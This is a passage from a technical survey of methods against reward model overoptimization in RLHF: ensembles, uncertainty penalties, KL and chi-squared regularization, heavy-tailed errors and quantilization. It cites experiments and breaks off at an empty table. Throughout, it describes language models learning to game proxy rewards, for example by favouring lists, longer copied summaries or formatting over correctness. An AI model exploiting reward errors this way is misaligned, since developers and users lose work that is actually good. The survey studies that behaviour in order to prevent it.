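At β = 0.1 the variance formula gives −10.6, although no model scored the response below −1. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the ensemble's scores could justify a value below the lowest score. They still recommend the variance formula as the default, because ensembles are usually too small to estimate the later terms of the expansion. With five models, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%.

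The formula can also be used to set λ without tuning, if β equals the coefficient of the KL penalty. Hahami and colleagues assume this for simplicity but note that the two coefficients have different purposes and need not be equal. The values used in practice have been very different. Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.1 in reinforcement learning runs, including some with a KL penalty of 0.01, for which the formula gives λ = 50. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely tuned λ may compensate for a badly calibrated variance.

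### The first experiments

Coste and colleagues tested ensembles with a version of the gold-reward design. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the language model had 1.4 billion, and the proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. The gold model labeled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the data, the researchers mislabeled 25% of the pairs to approximate how often human raters disagree. Each ensemble had five members that differed only in the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training data.

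The best-of-N experiments went up to N = 12,500. At that N, the gold reward was higher under all three ensemble rules (mean, minimum and variance penalty) than under the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Overoptimization had already hurt the single models by then, so a developer who could stop at the best N would gain less from an ensemble. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization, but the mean did when labels were noisy.

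The reinforcement learning experiments used proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm for RLHF. Without a KL penalty, using the ensemble's minimum score or penalizing variance among its scores reduced overoptimization but did not prevent it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably hurting performance. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization required a KL penalty of 0.2, which lowered the final gold reward considerably. With noisy labels, the variance among the ensemble's scores grew about 2.5-fold during training on the mean, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. Training on the mean evidently pushed the language model toward responses that some of the reward models overrated.

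This test favored ensembles because the labels came from the gold model itself. Apart from the random flips, the labels contained no bias relative to that model that all the proxies could learn.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data, where such biases can occur. They also varied the ensemble more deeply by pretraining five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each one into a reward model five times per task, which produced 25 reward models per task at each size. The 25 models in each group were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

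The differences appeared under optimization. When one reward model selected the best of N responses, models from other pretraining runs scored its choice much lower than models from the same run did. In best-of-16, two reward models from different runs chose different responses more than half the time. PPO increased the disagreement further, especially with a weak KL penalty.

An ensemble from different pretraining runs provides more protection than one whose members share a pretrained model. On the summarization task, a larger reward model scored the best-of-N response above the unoptimized model's response 85.3% of the time when a single reward model selected it. This rose to 87.3% for an ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds and 90% for one with different pretraining seeds, when both averaged their members' scores. The rule for combining scores mattered less. The mean was usually the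 best or close to it, and the minimum was worse overall, although the pessimistic rules did slightly better than the mean for the smaller models on summarization.

Some errors survived even when the ensemble members had different pretraining seeds. After PPO on a dataset about helpfulness, roughly half of the language model's answers were lists, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source, but when the reward was for factual consistency, they became shorter and left out numbers. All members of the ensemble scored these changes favorably, so there was little disagreement to penalize. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members can extrapolate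 in the same wrong direction.

### Uncertainty from a single reward model

Running several reward models takes memory that a developer could use for one larger and more accurate model. Averaging the members' weights into a single model avoids that cost but discards the disagreement. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, instead estimate uncertainty from the last layer of one reward model. Let e be the vector that the model computes for a response just before its output layer, and let M be the sum of eeᵀ over all responses in the preference data, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. The uncertainty is

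U = b · √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e)

where b sets the width of the confidence interval. This is close to the penalty in pessimistic maximum likelihood, and it is cheap because M⁻¹ needs computing only once. The theorem behind it assumes an infinitely wide network and allows an additional constant error.

In a test with a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model and a 7-billion-parameter proxy, U rose as the gap between proxy and gold reward widened. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models tracked the gap less well. On summarization, this disagreement did not rise steadily with the gap, and an ensemble of five had the same failures.

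Zhang and colleagues' training method, AdvPO, applies one worst-case reward function to all responses, whereas a penalty on each response assumes a separate worst case for each. AdvPO uses the reward function within a confidence region that gives the language model the smallest average lead over a set of reference responses. For example, let M be the identity matrix and b = 1, and suppose that half of the responses have e = (1, 1) and half have e = (1, −1). The separate penalties are 1.41 each. But the average vector is (1, 0), so a single reward function can lower the average reward by at most 1. An error along the second coordinate lowers half of the scores and raises the other half by the same amount. If the reference responses also average (1, 0), the penalty on the lead is zero.

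The next table gives win and loss rates for AdvPO's responses, as judged by GPT-4 and human labelers. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| AdvPO compared with | Dialogue: wins / losses | Summarization: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0% / 20.0% | 75.0% / 18.0% |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5% / 25.0% | 55.0% / 39.0% |
| Separate penalties from three 3-billion-parameter models | 43.0% / 30.5% | 77.0% / 20.0% |
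| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5% / 30.5% | 74.0% / 17.0% |

On summarization, AdvPO's lead over PPO shrinks from 57 points to 16 when PPO also gets the reference responses. Much of the gain on this task therefore came from having good examples to compare against rather than from pessimism.

A more recent method lowers the scores of unusual responses. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses from the language model. They then subtract a multiple of the network's squared prediction error from the score, assuming that this error is larger for responses unlike those in the training data. They test the method with best-of-N on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). They train the network only on responses to GSM8K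 problems. Each cell below gives the highest accuracy for any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

| Problems | Reward alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% / 71.5% | 82.6% / 81.1% | 81.3% / 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% / 8.5% | 12.3% / 10.1% | 13.6% / 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% / 1.7% | 18.5% / 11.0% | 22.9% / 22.1% |

The penalty clearly helps, and by much more than the 1 to 2% gain of the pessimistic best-of-N rule based on standard errors. But on the two harder sets, ignoring the reward and choosing the most typical response worked best, and even on GSM8K this came within a point of the full method at N = 512. In one example, the reward model ranked a wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th, probably because the answer did not follow the required format. The penalty seems to work partly as a second measure of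 quality that favors ordinary, well-formatted answers. It can help in this way even if it estimates the reward model's error poorly.

### Pessimism inside training

Banerjee and colleagues put the uncertainty into the KL penalty. Ordinary PPO gives the logarithm of the density ratio the same weight for every response. Their version multiplies this term by the variance of the response's estimated reward, so it penalizes raising the probability of an uncertain response more heavily. They trained 80 language models with each method for each of seven combinations of language model and reward source. In the GPT-2 runs, which used an ensemble of ten reward models, the estimated risk of ending up worse than the reference policy, measured with a separate, larger reward model, fell from 29% to 5%. Average reward did not differ significantly. The risk also fell in the other six combinations, by between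 5 and 29 percentage points.

These experiments do not isolate the value of knowing which responses are uncertain. In the other six combinations, a prompted language model gave each response a range of scores on a scale from 1 to 100. The variance exceeds 1 whenever the range is wider than about 3.5 points, so the new method probably had a much heavier KL penalty overall than ordinary PPO. That alone would make training results less variable. These six combinations also took the midpoint of the range as the true reward, so the setup excluded systematic error.

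*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a method that reduces the reward if the ensemble's members disagree about an action or if human annotators' ratings vary widely. Ratings can vary widely even when the reward model is accurate, since people may want different things.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) makes the reward model itself pessimistic, so it needs no ensemble. The method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model. At each step it samples a set of responses, 64 in the main runs, and finds the one with the highest current score. It then adjusts the reward model to lower that score relative to a reference response's, while still fitting the raters' comparisons. The reward model is trained adversarially, much as in regularized preference optimization, but against best-of-N sampling instead of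 a KL-penalized policy.

Xu and colleagues tested PET on summarization with a 1-billion-parameter language model. The table shows how often a larger language model preferred the trained model's summaries to human ones.

| Reward model used in PPO | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| After PET | 36.0% | 40.8% |

PET made the KL penalty unnecessary, and using both was worse than using either alone. But PET's best result was only 0.6 points better than ordinary PPO with a KL penalty. The advantage was larger on a second task, continuing movie reviews in a positive tone, where the same model supplied the preference labels and the final evaluation. PET with PPO reached 98.3% on that task, compared with 91.8% for ordinary PPO with a KL penalty and 95.0% for DPO. PET's guarantee depends on much the same assumptions as the one for regularized preference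 optimization, so it doesn't protect against a bias that raters share.

### Errors that all members share

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain mathematically why ensembles miss errors like the preference for lists. Write model j's score as rⱼ = q + c + uⱼ, where q is the response's true quality, c is the common-mode error, and uⱼ is the model's own error. Disagreement depends only on the uⱼ. Substituting into the pessimistic reward gives

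r̃ = q + c − β log((1/J) Σ e^(−uⱼ/β))

The common-mode error c remains in full at every β, and therefore also under the mean and the minimum. The variance penalty does not remove it either.

Changing the formula that combines the scores would not reveal an error that all the models share. Suppose five reward models all score a response at 3. Its quality could be 3 with no error, or 1 with a shared error of 2. The scores are the same in both cases, so any formula applied to them gives the same result. Afrin and Shihab prove that, in general, this shared, or common-mode, error cannot be identified from the scores without outside evidence or further assumptions. Outside evidence could be a human judgment or, for a mathematics problem, a check of the answer.

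The correlation between the members' errors determines how much averaging helps. If each of J models has error variance σ² and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ, the error of the mean has variance

σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

If J reward models have errors with variance σ² and pairwise correlation ρ, the error of their average has variance σ²(1 + (J − 1)ρ)/J. Averaging J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent models would give the same variance, so this is the effective number of independent models. With 5 models and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 0.6σ² and the effective number is about 1.7. At the same correlation, 10 models would raise the effective number only to about 1.8, and no number of models could raise it above 2.

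Afrin and Shihab also show that if the error of the ensemble's mean score has variance v and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, the selected response's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v log N) on average, apart from any constant shift for the prompt. With σ = 1 and N = 1,024, this bound is 3.72 for one model, 2.88 for five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 1.67 for five independent models. Unless v is zero, the bound keeps rising with N, whatever the size of the ensemble.

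Measured error correlations are high enough to reduce the benefit of an ensemble, though the best measurements are of language models that judge responses directly. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judges were equivalent to about two independent ones, that adding judges beyond five gave almost no benefit, and that no reweighting could make up the difference. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. If reward models behave similarly, an ensemble of five that differ only in seed is equivalent to about two independent models.

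Such estimates can overstate the problem if the measure of true quality is noisy, because its noise looks like an error that all the models share. Suppose five models have independent errors with a variance of 1, and a gold reward model adds independent noise with a variance of 0.5. The models' errors then appear to have a correlation of one third, and the effective number of models appears to be 2.1 instead of 5. Afrin and Shihab show that two gold measures with independent errors would remove this distortion, but finding two is difficult in practice. The rankings from their two held-out reward models had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

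Their best-of-N audit compared several ways of combining five reward models on GSM8K, where checking the final answer gives the true quality. A small language model generated 32 candidate answers to each problem. The table shows the results for 120 test problems.

| Rule | Correct answers selected |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 7.5% |
| Mean | 10.0% |
| Minimum | 10.8% |
| Mean with uncertainty penalty | 10.8% |
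| Weights based on the error covariance | 10.8% |

No rule differed reliably from the mean, and the gap between 10.0% and 10.8% is a single problem. The language model solved only 3% of problems per attempt, so most sets of candidates contained no correct answer, and the audit could easily have missed a moderate advantage for pessimism. Ensembles of five models did select more correct answers than single models, by 2.8 percentage points on average, and their scores overstated quality less. This agrees with earlier results from Eisenstein and colleagues, in which using an ensemble mattered more than the rule for combining its scores.

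### Ensembles and shaping on the same responses

In the ten-model example, the flagged response has a mean score of 2.2 and the other response has a mean score of 2. In KL-penalized training with a coefficient of 0.1, this difference of 0.2 multiplies the flagged response's probability relative to the other's by 7.4. If the reference score is zero, LSC turns the means into −0.105 and −0.127, which reduces the factor to 1.24. Training on the shaped scores would therefore still favor the flagged response, but only slightly, while the pessimistic reward with β = 1 would strongly favor the other response.

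Which result is better depends on whether the two low scores are correct. If the eight high scores are correct instead, the flagged response is better, and pessimism has rejected it because of two faulty models. LSC ignores the disagreement between models, so it cannot make that mistake, but it also cannot reject the flagged response if the two low scores are correct.

Shaping has one advantage over ensembles when all members share an error. Suppose the error adds 3 points to a response whose true lead over the reference is 2. Every ensemble rule passes on the full 3 points, but the LSC reward rises by only 0.12. The protection is much weaker for responses that score below the reference. If the true lead is −3, the same error raises the LSC reward by 2.36, so training still strongly rewards exploiting a bias that makes poor responses look acceptable. Another drawback is that LSC shrinks a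 real improvement of 3 points as much as a false one.

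## KL and chi-squared penalties as protection against wrong rewards

The KL penalty in the standard training objective also hedges against reward model error, and it does so without an ensemble, a shaping function, or an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty. Developers usually justify it as a way to keep the language model close to responses that the reward model can judge. But like LSC and the soft minimum, it has an equivalent worst-case formula, in which an opponent alters the rewards themselves.

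### The opponent behind the KL penalty

*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) proves that, for a broad class of objectives that includes expected reward minus a KL penalty, the best value any policy can reach equals the value of a game in which an opponent replaces the reward function and is penalized for changing it. The regularized policy is also optimal for the reward function the opponent chooses, even without the regularization.

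Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, turned the price into a limit. With a KL coefficient of β, the opponent may subtract any amounts Δ(y) from the rewards, including negative amounts, as long as

Σ π₀(y) · e^(Δ(y)/β) ≤ 1

The worst choice against a policy π is

Δ(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y))

To see why, let q(y) = π₀(y) · e^(Δ(y)/β), which sums to at most 1. The average amount that the opponent takes from π is then

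Σ π(y)Δ(y) = β · KL(π ‖ π₀) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/q(y))

The last sum is never negative, and it is zero when q = π, so the opponent can take at most β · KL(π ‖ π₀), which is the penalty.

The table shows this calculation for three responses, with β = 1 and the optimal policy. The last column shows how much LSC would change each score if the reference score were 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Score | Trained probability | Opponent's change | LSC's change |
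|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0 | 0.14 | +1.28 | −0.31 |
| b | 0.40 | 1 | 0.30 | +0.28 | −0.69 |
| c | 0.10 | 3 | 0.56 | −1.72 | −2.13 |

The opponent lowers the reward of c, whose probability rose the most, and raises the other two until all three responses are worth 1.28. Every policy is optimal when all responses earn the same reward, so the optimality result of Husain and colleagues is weaker than it sounds. Brekelmans and colleagues give a more useful guarantee, which is that the trained policy earns at least 1.28 on average under every reward function the opponent could have chosen. Its average proxy reward is 1.98, and the difference of 0.70 is the KL penalty.

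LSC's change depends only on the score. It lowers c's score by 2.13 points before training begins, whereas the opponent lowers a response's score only after its probability has risen. This difference shrinks as training approaches the optimum, where π/π₀ equals e^(r/β)/Z. The opponent's change is then r − β log Z, which also rises with the score. Combining the two methods by training on the LSC scores with the same KL penalty would raise c's probability to 21% instead of 56%. But neither discount depends on how well the preference data support a particular score.

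The limit on the opponent also shows which errors the penalty covers. If a response has probability p under the reference policy, the opponent can lower its reward by at most β log(1/p). With β = 0.1, that is 1.4 points for a one-in-a-million response, so the guarantee does not cover a reward model that overrates such a response by 10 points.

### What the KL penalty does in training

In 2022, Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty did little more than a shorter training run would have. Across several penalty strengths, the gold reward depended only on the KL divergence the language model reached. A stronger penalty just made the gold reward level off earlier. At any given divergence, the penalty increased the proxy reward without measurably improving the gold reward, so they set the penalty to zero in their other experiments. They warned that the result could be sensitive to hyperparameters.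 PPO also limits how far each update moves from a recent version of the policy, which may have reduced the explicit penalty's effect.

Later results are compatible with this finding. Xu and colleagues found that ordinary PPO did far worse on summarization without a KL penalty, and Coste and colleagues prevented overoptimization of a single reward model with a large penalty. Neither result shows that the penalty is better than stopping training at the right time. Aouad and colleagues compared best-of-N with reweighting 8,192 sampled responses by e^(r/β), the exact optimum of KL-penalized training. The peak gold reward grew with the amount of preference data in nearly the same way with both methods.

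Other restraints can replace the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests gradient regularization, which penalizes large training gradients, and reference resets, which periodically set the reference policy to the current one. Gradient regularization held up well with less accurate reward models, while resets did slightly better with the most accurate one, which left less to exploit. On GSM8K, a small Qwen model trained without regularization optimized mainly for the formatting reward and became less accurate. Gradient regularization prevented this.

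Not every penalty of this general kind works. Entropy regularization rewards a policy for being random, without comparing it to a reference policy. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested it on summarization with Pythia language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, all three overoptimized quickly regardless of the strength of the entropy bonus, although KL-penalized training worked well at that rate. At 10⁻⁷, the smallest model improved about as much without the entropy bonus as with it. The 2.8-billion-parameter model never improved on its starting point, even at half that rate.

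Çağatan and Akgün attribute the failures to the lack of a restoring force. A KL penalty grows as the language model drifts away from the reference policy, which pulls it back, but an entropy bonus gives a response more reward the less likely the model is to write it. Much tighter limits on each PPO update did not stop the drift. Reversing the bonus's sign, so that training penalized randomness, prevented overoptimization in the smallest model but not in the 2.8-billion-parameter one. Each configuration had only one run, so the odd result that the middle-sized model was the least stable may be due to chance.

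The worst-case formula gives a reason to expect this difference. Brekelmans and colleagues show that with an entropy bonus, the opponent's worst changes never lower a reward, so the guarantee is of little use to a developer who fears that the reward model overrates responses.

### When the errors have heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can fail completely when the error in the proxy reward is heavy-tailed. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) The paper writes the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t.

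For example, suppose that under the reference policy the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for t above 1. A new policy raises this probability to 1/√t and otherwise leaves the relative probabilities unchanged. The last column is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance from the reference policy.

| t | Responses with an error above t | Rise in average proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence |
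|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 1% | 150 | 0.22 | 10⁸ |
| 10⁶ | 0.1% | 1,500 | 0.034 | 10¹² |
| 10⁸ | 0.01% | 15,000 | 0.0045 | 10¹⁶ |

The proxy reward grows without limit while the KL divergence shrinks toward zero. If true quality is light-tailed, its average must return to the reference policy's average, because a small divergence can then change it only slightly. Kwa and colleagues prove this for any heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean. They add that such policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, so whether training finds them depends on how it proceeds.

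By contrast, if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the optimal policy's true quality rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided quality has no upper limit. Without independence, this can fail. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error is zero for very good and very bad responses but noisy for middling ones. The proxy is right on average at every level of quality, yet selecting ever higher scores brings average quality back to its starting point of zero.

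Kwa and colleagues also tested two public reward models. Scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails. An automated search for high-scoring token strings found nothing that would make the construction work. Using the best string 1% of the time would have added 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. A stronger search might find higher-scoring strings, but the results suggest that heavy tails do not explain the overoptimization observed so far. They suspect a dependence between error and quality instead.

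### Ceilings and unbounded curves

A ceiling on each response's reward removes the heavy upper tail. If no response can score more than 5 points above the reference policy's average, replacing a random 0.1% of that policy's responses with high-scoring ones adds at most 0.005 to the average reward. LSC, the centered sigmoid and ELA all have such a ceiling.

An unbounded concave function may not make a heavy tail light. LELA is nearly a straight line at high scores, so it leaves the tail as heavy as before. The Inada family with γ = 0.5 grows like a square root, which turns a tail of 1/t³ into one of 1/t⁶, which is lighter but still heavy by the definition above.

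The logarithm, log(1 + z), is a borderline case. It turns a tail of 1/t³ into e^(−3t), which is light, so a tiny KL divergence can no longer produce a large reward. But the KL coefficient β still determines whether the optimum is finite. If β is below one third, the penalized objective can grow without limit, because the reward from an extreme error rises faster than the KL penalty for making that error more likely.

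The ceiling must apply to each response's reward. Kwa and colleagues consider a developer who passes the policy's average reward through a sigmoid instead. A few extreme errors can bring the sigmoid's output close to its ceiling, and the objective can then be improved only by reducing the KL divergence. With heavy-tailed errors, all nearly optimal policies have almost no more true quality than the reference policy.

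Bounding a reward can also introduce an error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks, whose real profits and losses are heavy-tailed. With a bounded reward, the agent would have no reason to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one. A ceiling distorts the reward unless the value itself levels off, so the case for a ceiling is stronger when extreme scores are mostly error.

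### The chi-squared penalty

The chi-squared divergence is

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y)²/π₀(y) − 1

The chi-squared divergence equals the coverage coefficient C(π) minus 1 when the data come from the reference policy. C(π) averages the density ratio, while KL averages its logarithm, so a chi-squared penalty penalizes a large increase in a rare response's probability much more than a KL penalty does.

This is the right quantity if the reward model's average squared error is known. Let e(y) be the score minus the true reward, and let ε² be the average of e² over the reference policy's responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

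Σ π(y)e(y) = Σ π₀(y) · (π(y)/π₀(y)) · e(y) ≤ ε · √C(π)

A policy's average true reward is therefore at least its average score minus ε√C(π). This lower confidence bound applies to the policy as a whole, and the three-step argument of Jin and colleagues still works with ε√C(π) in place of Γ. It shows that the policy with the highest lower bound has an average true reward at most 2ε√C(π*) below that of any comparison policy π*. A chi-squared penalty with a suitable coefficient gives the same guarantee.

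No method can do much better than the chi-squared penalty when the developer knows only ε about the errors. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that for any method and any achievable coverage coefficient C of at least 16, there is a problem in which the method loses at least ¼ε√C. With ε = 0.1 and C = 16, every method loses at least 0.1 on some problem, and the chi-squared penalty limits the loss to 0.8.

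A KL penalty would need the average of exp(e(y)/β) to be small, which is a much stronger requirement than a small mean squared error. With β = 0.1, the opponent in the KL game could lower the reward of a one-in-a-million response by only 1.4 points. A reward model with ε = 0.1 could overrate that response by 100 points, because the response's squared error has a weight of only one millionth in the average.

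Errors shared by every member of an ensemble also count toward ε, so the chi-squared bound covers them. However, the bound treats reliable and unreliable scores alike. If the reference policy often writes sycophantic answers and the reward model overrates them, ε is large and the penalty must be strong for every response.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) states a similar bound in terms of the correlation ρ between proxy and true reward under the reference policy. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 there. The proxy is then ρ times the true reward plus an uncorrelated error with variance 1 − ρ², and the same inequality gives

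true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)) / ρ

With ρ = 0.8, a proxy gain of 2 guarantees a true gain of at least 1.0 if the chi-squared divergence is 4, and at least 0.25 if it is 9. At a divergence of 16, the bound is −0.5, so the policy could be worse than the reference policy. For tasks with several steps, *Correlated Proxies* applies the divergence to occupancy measures.

χPO, introduced in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), adds the chi-squared penalty to DPO by changing one line. DPO represents a response's reward as β log(π/π₀), plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. χPO adds β · π/π₀ to this. If a response's reward is 11.3 points above that of a response whose probability is unchanged, then at β = 1 DPO has to make it about 81,000 times as likely as under the reference policy to fit the gap, while χPO makes it only 10 times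 as likely.

For χPO, the number of comparisons needed to match a given policy depends on that policy's coverage coefficient alone. The reference policy has a coefficient of 1, so training should never produce a policy much worse than it. Huang, Zhan and colleagues also prove that adding a supervised loss to DPO, as regularized preference optimization does, can't give such a guarantee without the convexity assumption, which large language models don't satisfy. Their guarantee for χPO assumes that the compared responses came from the reference policy, which was not true in Barla and colleagues' bandit.

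Experiments with the chi-squared penalty have had mixed results. In tests by Barla and colleagues, it did better than DPO with a supervised loss but worse than their ensemble method. Çağatan and Akgün report that they could not reproduce the published results for chi-squared regularization.

### Pessimism at the time of answering

KL divergence understates the risk of best-of-N. The coverage coefficient of best-of-N is N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2. Going from N = 64 to N = 1,024 less than doubles the KL divergence but raises the coefficient from about 32 to about 512. The possible error therefore grows with the square root of N, while the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of N.

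Suppose that one response in 1,000 is worthless but scores 1, while the rest have a true reward of 0.5 and are scored correctly. The reward model looks excellent, with ε = 0.03. Best-of-10 picks a worthless response 1% of the time, best-of-1,000 does so 63% of the time, and best-of-10,000 almost always does.

Huang, Block and colleagues prove that best-of-N can be optimal if N is well chosen and the reference policy gives enough probability to every response that the comparison policy favors. If the reference policy covers those responses well only on average, best-of-N falls short of the best possible guarantee, and its performance gets worse once N passes a threshold. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, also draws N responses and scores them. It then uses rejection sampling, which accepts responses at random with probabilities based on their scores, to approximate the optimal policy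 under a chi-squared penalty. In the example, with a penalty coefficient of 0.1, that policy gives a worthless response 0.6% of the time, and drawing more samples only brings the method closer to that rate.

On GSM8K, with a public reward model and several language models, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while its scores kept rising. InferenceTimePessimism's accuracy did not fall, and its scores stopped rising beyond a certain N. It also reached a higher peak accuracy than best-of-N in several of the paper's comparisons. Its main advantage is that developers don't have to tune N, though they still have to choose the penalty's coefficient.

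### A chi-squared penalty is also a shaping function

The policy that maximizes expected reward minus (β/2) · χ²(π ‖ π₀) has a simple form. Setting the derivative to zero, with the constraint that probabilities sum to 1, gives

π(y)/π₀(y) = 1 + (r(y) − r̄)/β

where r̄ is the reference policy's average score on the prompt. This holds as long as the right side is never negative. Otherwise the lowest-scoring responses get zero probability and the formula's constant changes. The density ratio therefore rises in a straight line with the score, whereas under a KL penalty it rises exponentially.

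For the three responses in the first table, r̄ is 0.7, and with β = 1 the density ratios are 0.3, 1.3 and 3.3. The trained probabilities are 0.15, 0.52 and 0.33, so b replaces c as the most likely response. The two penalties differ much more when errors are rare. Suppose nearly all responses score 0, but one in a million scores 20 by mistake. With β = 1, the KL-penalized policy gives that response 99.8% of the time and the chi-squared policy gives it 0.002% of the time. The two coefficients are not on the same scale, but rescaling them doesn't change the fact that the density ratio grows exponentially with reward under KL and linearly under chi-squared.

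The same policy results from a KL penalty with coefficient 1 and the shaped reward

log(1 + (r − r̄)/β)

because KL-penalized training multiplies each response's probability by the exponential of its reward. This shaping function is concave, and its reference score is the reference policy's average. In this case, then, concave shaping and pessimism coincide exactly. The shaped reward inherits the chi-squared guarantee, without any estimate of how uncertain each score is and without any assumption that high scores have poor coverage.

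The equivalence holds at the exact optimum, which training only approximates. The guarantee requires a β that suits the reward model's average error, so a curve chosen for other reasons may be far too steep or too flat. Unlike this logarithmic curve, LSC levels off completely at high scores, so with a KL penalty it caps how much more likely a response above the reference score can become relative to one at the reference score. At low scores LSC is nearly straight, whereas the logarithm falls without limit as r approaches r̄ − β. The chi-squared policy therefore nearly eliminates responses that score β below average, while LSC penalizes them about as much as the raw score does.

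## Quantilization and the limit that bounded shaping sets

A quantilizer limits the largest density ratio, rather than the average as a chi-squared penalty does, so no response can become more than a fixed number of times likelier than it was under the reference policy. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and its *New paper* (2015) summarizes her argument. One of her examples is an agent designed to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer picks at random from the top few percent of some distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a human might take, instead of taking the action with the highest expected utility.

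### How a quantilizer works

For a language model, the actions are responses and the distribution is the reference policy π₀. Rank the responses by score and find the threshold that separates the top fraction q of the reference policy's output from the rest. The quantilizer then gives each response the probability

Q(y) = π₀(y)/q above the threshold, and 0 below it

Responses exactly at the threshold share the remaining probability. With q = 1, the quantilizer is the reference policy, and as q shrinks, it approaches always giving the top-scoring response. In practice, a developer can draw N responses from the reference policy, score them, keep the best qN and return one of those at random. With N = 1,000 and q = 0.01, the developer picks at random from the top 10.

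The sampling version obeys the same limit. A response with probability p under the reference policy appears pN times on average among the N draws, and the last step picks each copy with probability at most 1/(qN). Its final probability is therefore at most p/q. Now let c(y) be any cost that the score leaves out, as long as it is never negative. Then

Σ Q(y)c(y) ≤ (1/q) · Σ π₀(y)c(y)

Quantilization raises the average hidden cost to at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The proof doesn't depend on the scores, so this bound holds even for a worthless reward model.

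With q = 0.01, the factor is 100. Suppose the reference policy writes a dangerous response once in 100,000 tries, and each one does 1,000 units of harm. Its average harm is 0.01 units per response, so the quantilizer's is at most 1 unit. The quantilizer's average reaches 1 unit only if the reward model ranks every dangerous response in the top 1%.

Best-of-N is the case where the developer keeps one response, so its limit is N. Best-of-100 and the 1% quantilizer have the same limit, but the quantilizer's responses average the 99.5th percentile of scores, while best-of-100's average the 99.0th. No policy with the same limit can get a higher average score than the quantilizer, because the quantilizer already gives the top responses as much probability as the limit allows.

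The right q depends on how large the hidden cost might be. Suppose that under the reference policy, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the hidden cost averages k. The quantilizer's average true reward is at least 1 − q/2 − k/q. With k = 0.005, this lower bound is 0.495 at q = 1 (plain imitation), 0.90 at q = 0.1, and 0.495 again at q = 0.01. Developers rarely know k. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies agents whose observed rewards may be wrong, and its list of open problems includes how a quantilizing agent could adapt its threshold as it learns.

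This guarantee uses the average overestimate k, while the chi-squared guarantee uses the root mean square error ε. A quantilizer has a coverage coefficient of 1/q, so the chi-squared argument limits its loss from overrated responses to ε/√q. If the reward model overrates a fraction p of the reference policy's responses by the same amount and scores the rest correctly, the quantilizer's limit of k/q is tighter whenever p is smaller than q. The quantilizer's guarantee is therefore better suited to rare, large errors.

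### Errors in the other direction

The guarantee requires that the hidden part of the reward never be positive. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, lets it be positive or negative and assumes only that it averages at least −k over a set of human demonstrations, which serve as the reference policy. The strategy with the best guarantee then depends on the range of values the hidden part can take.

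| Hidden part of the reward | Best guarantee |
|---|---|
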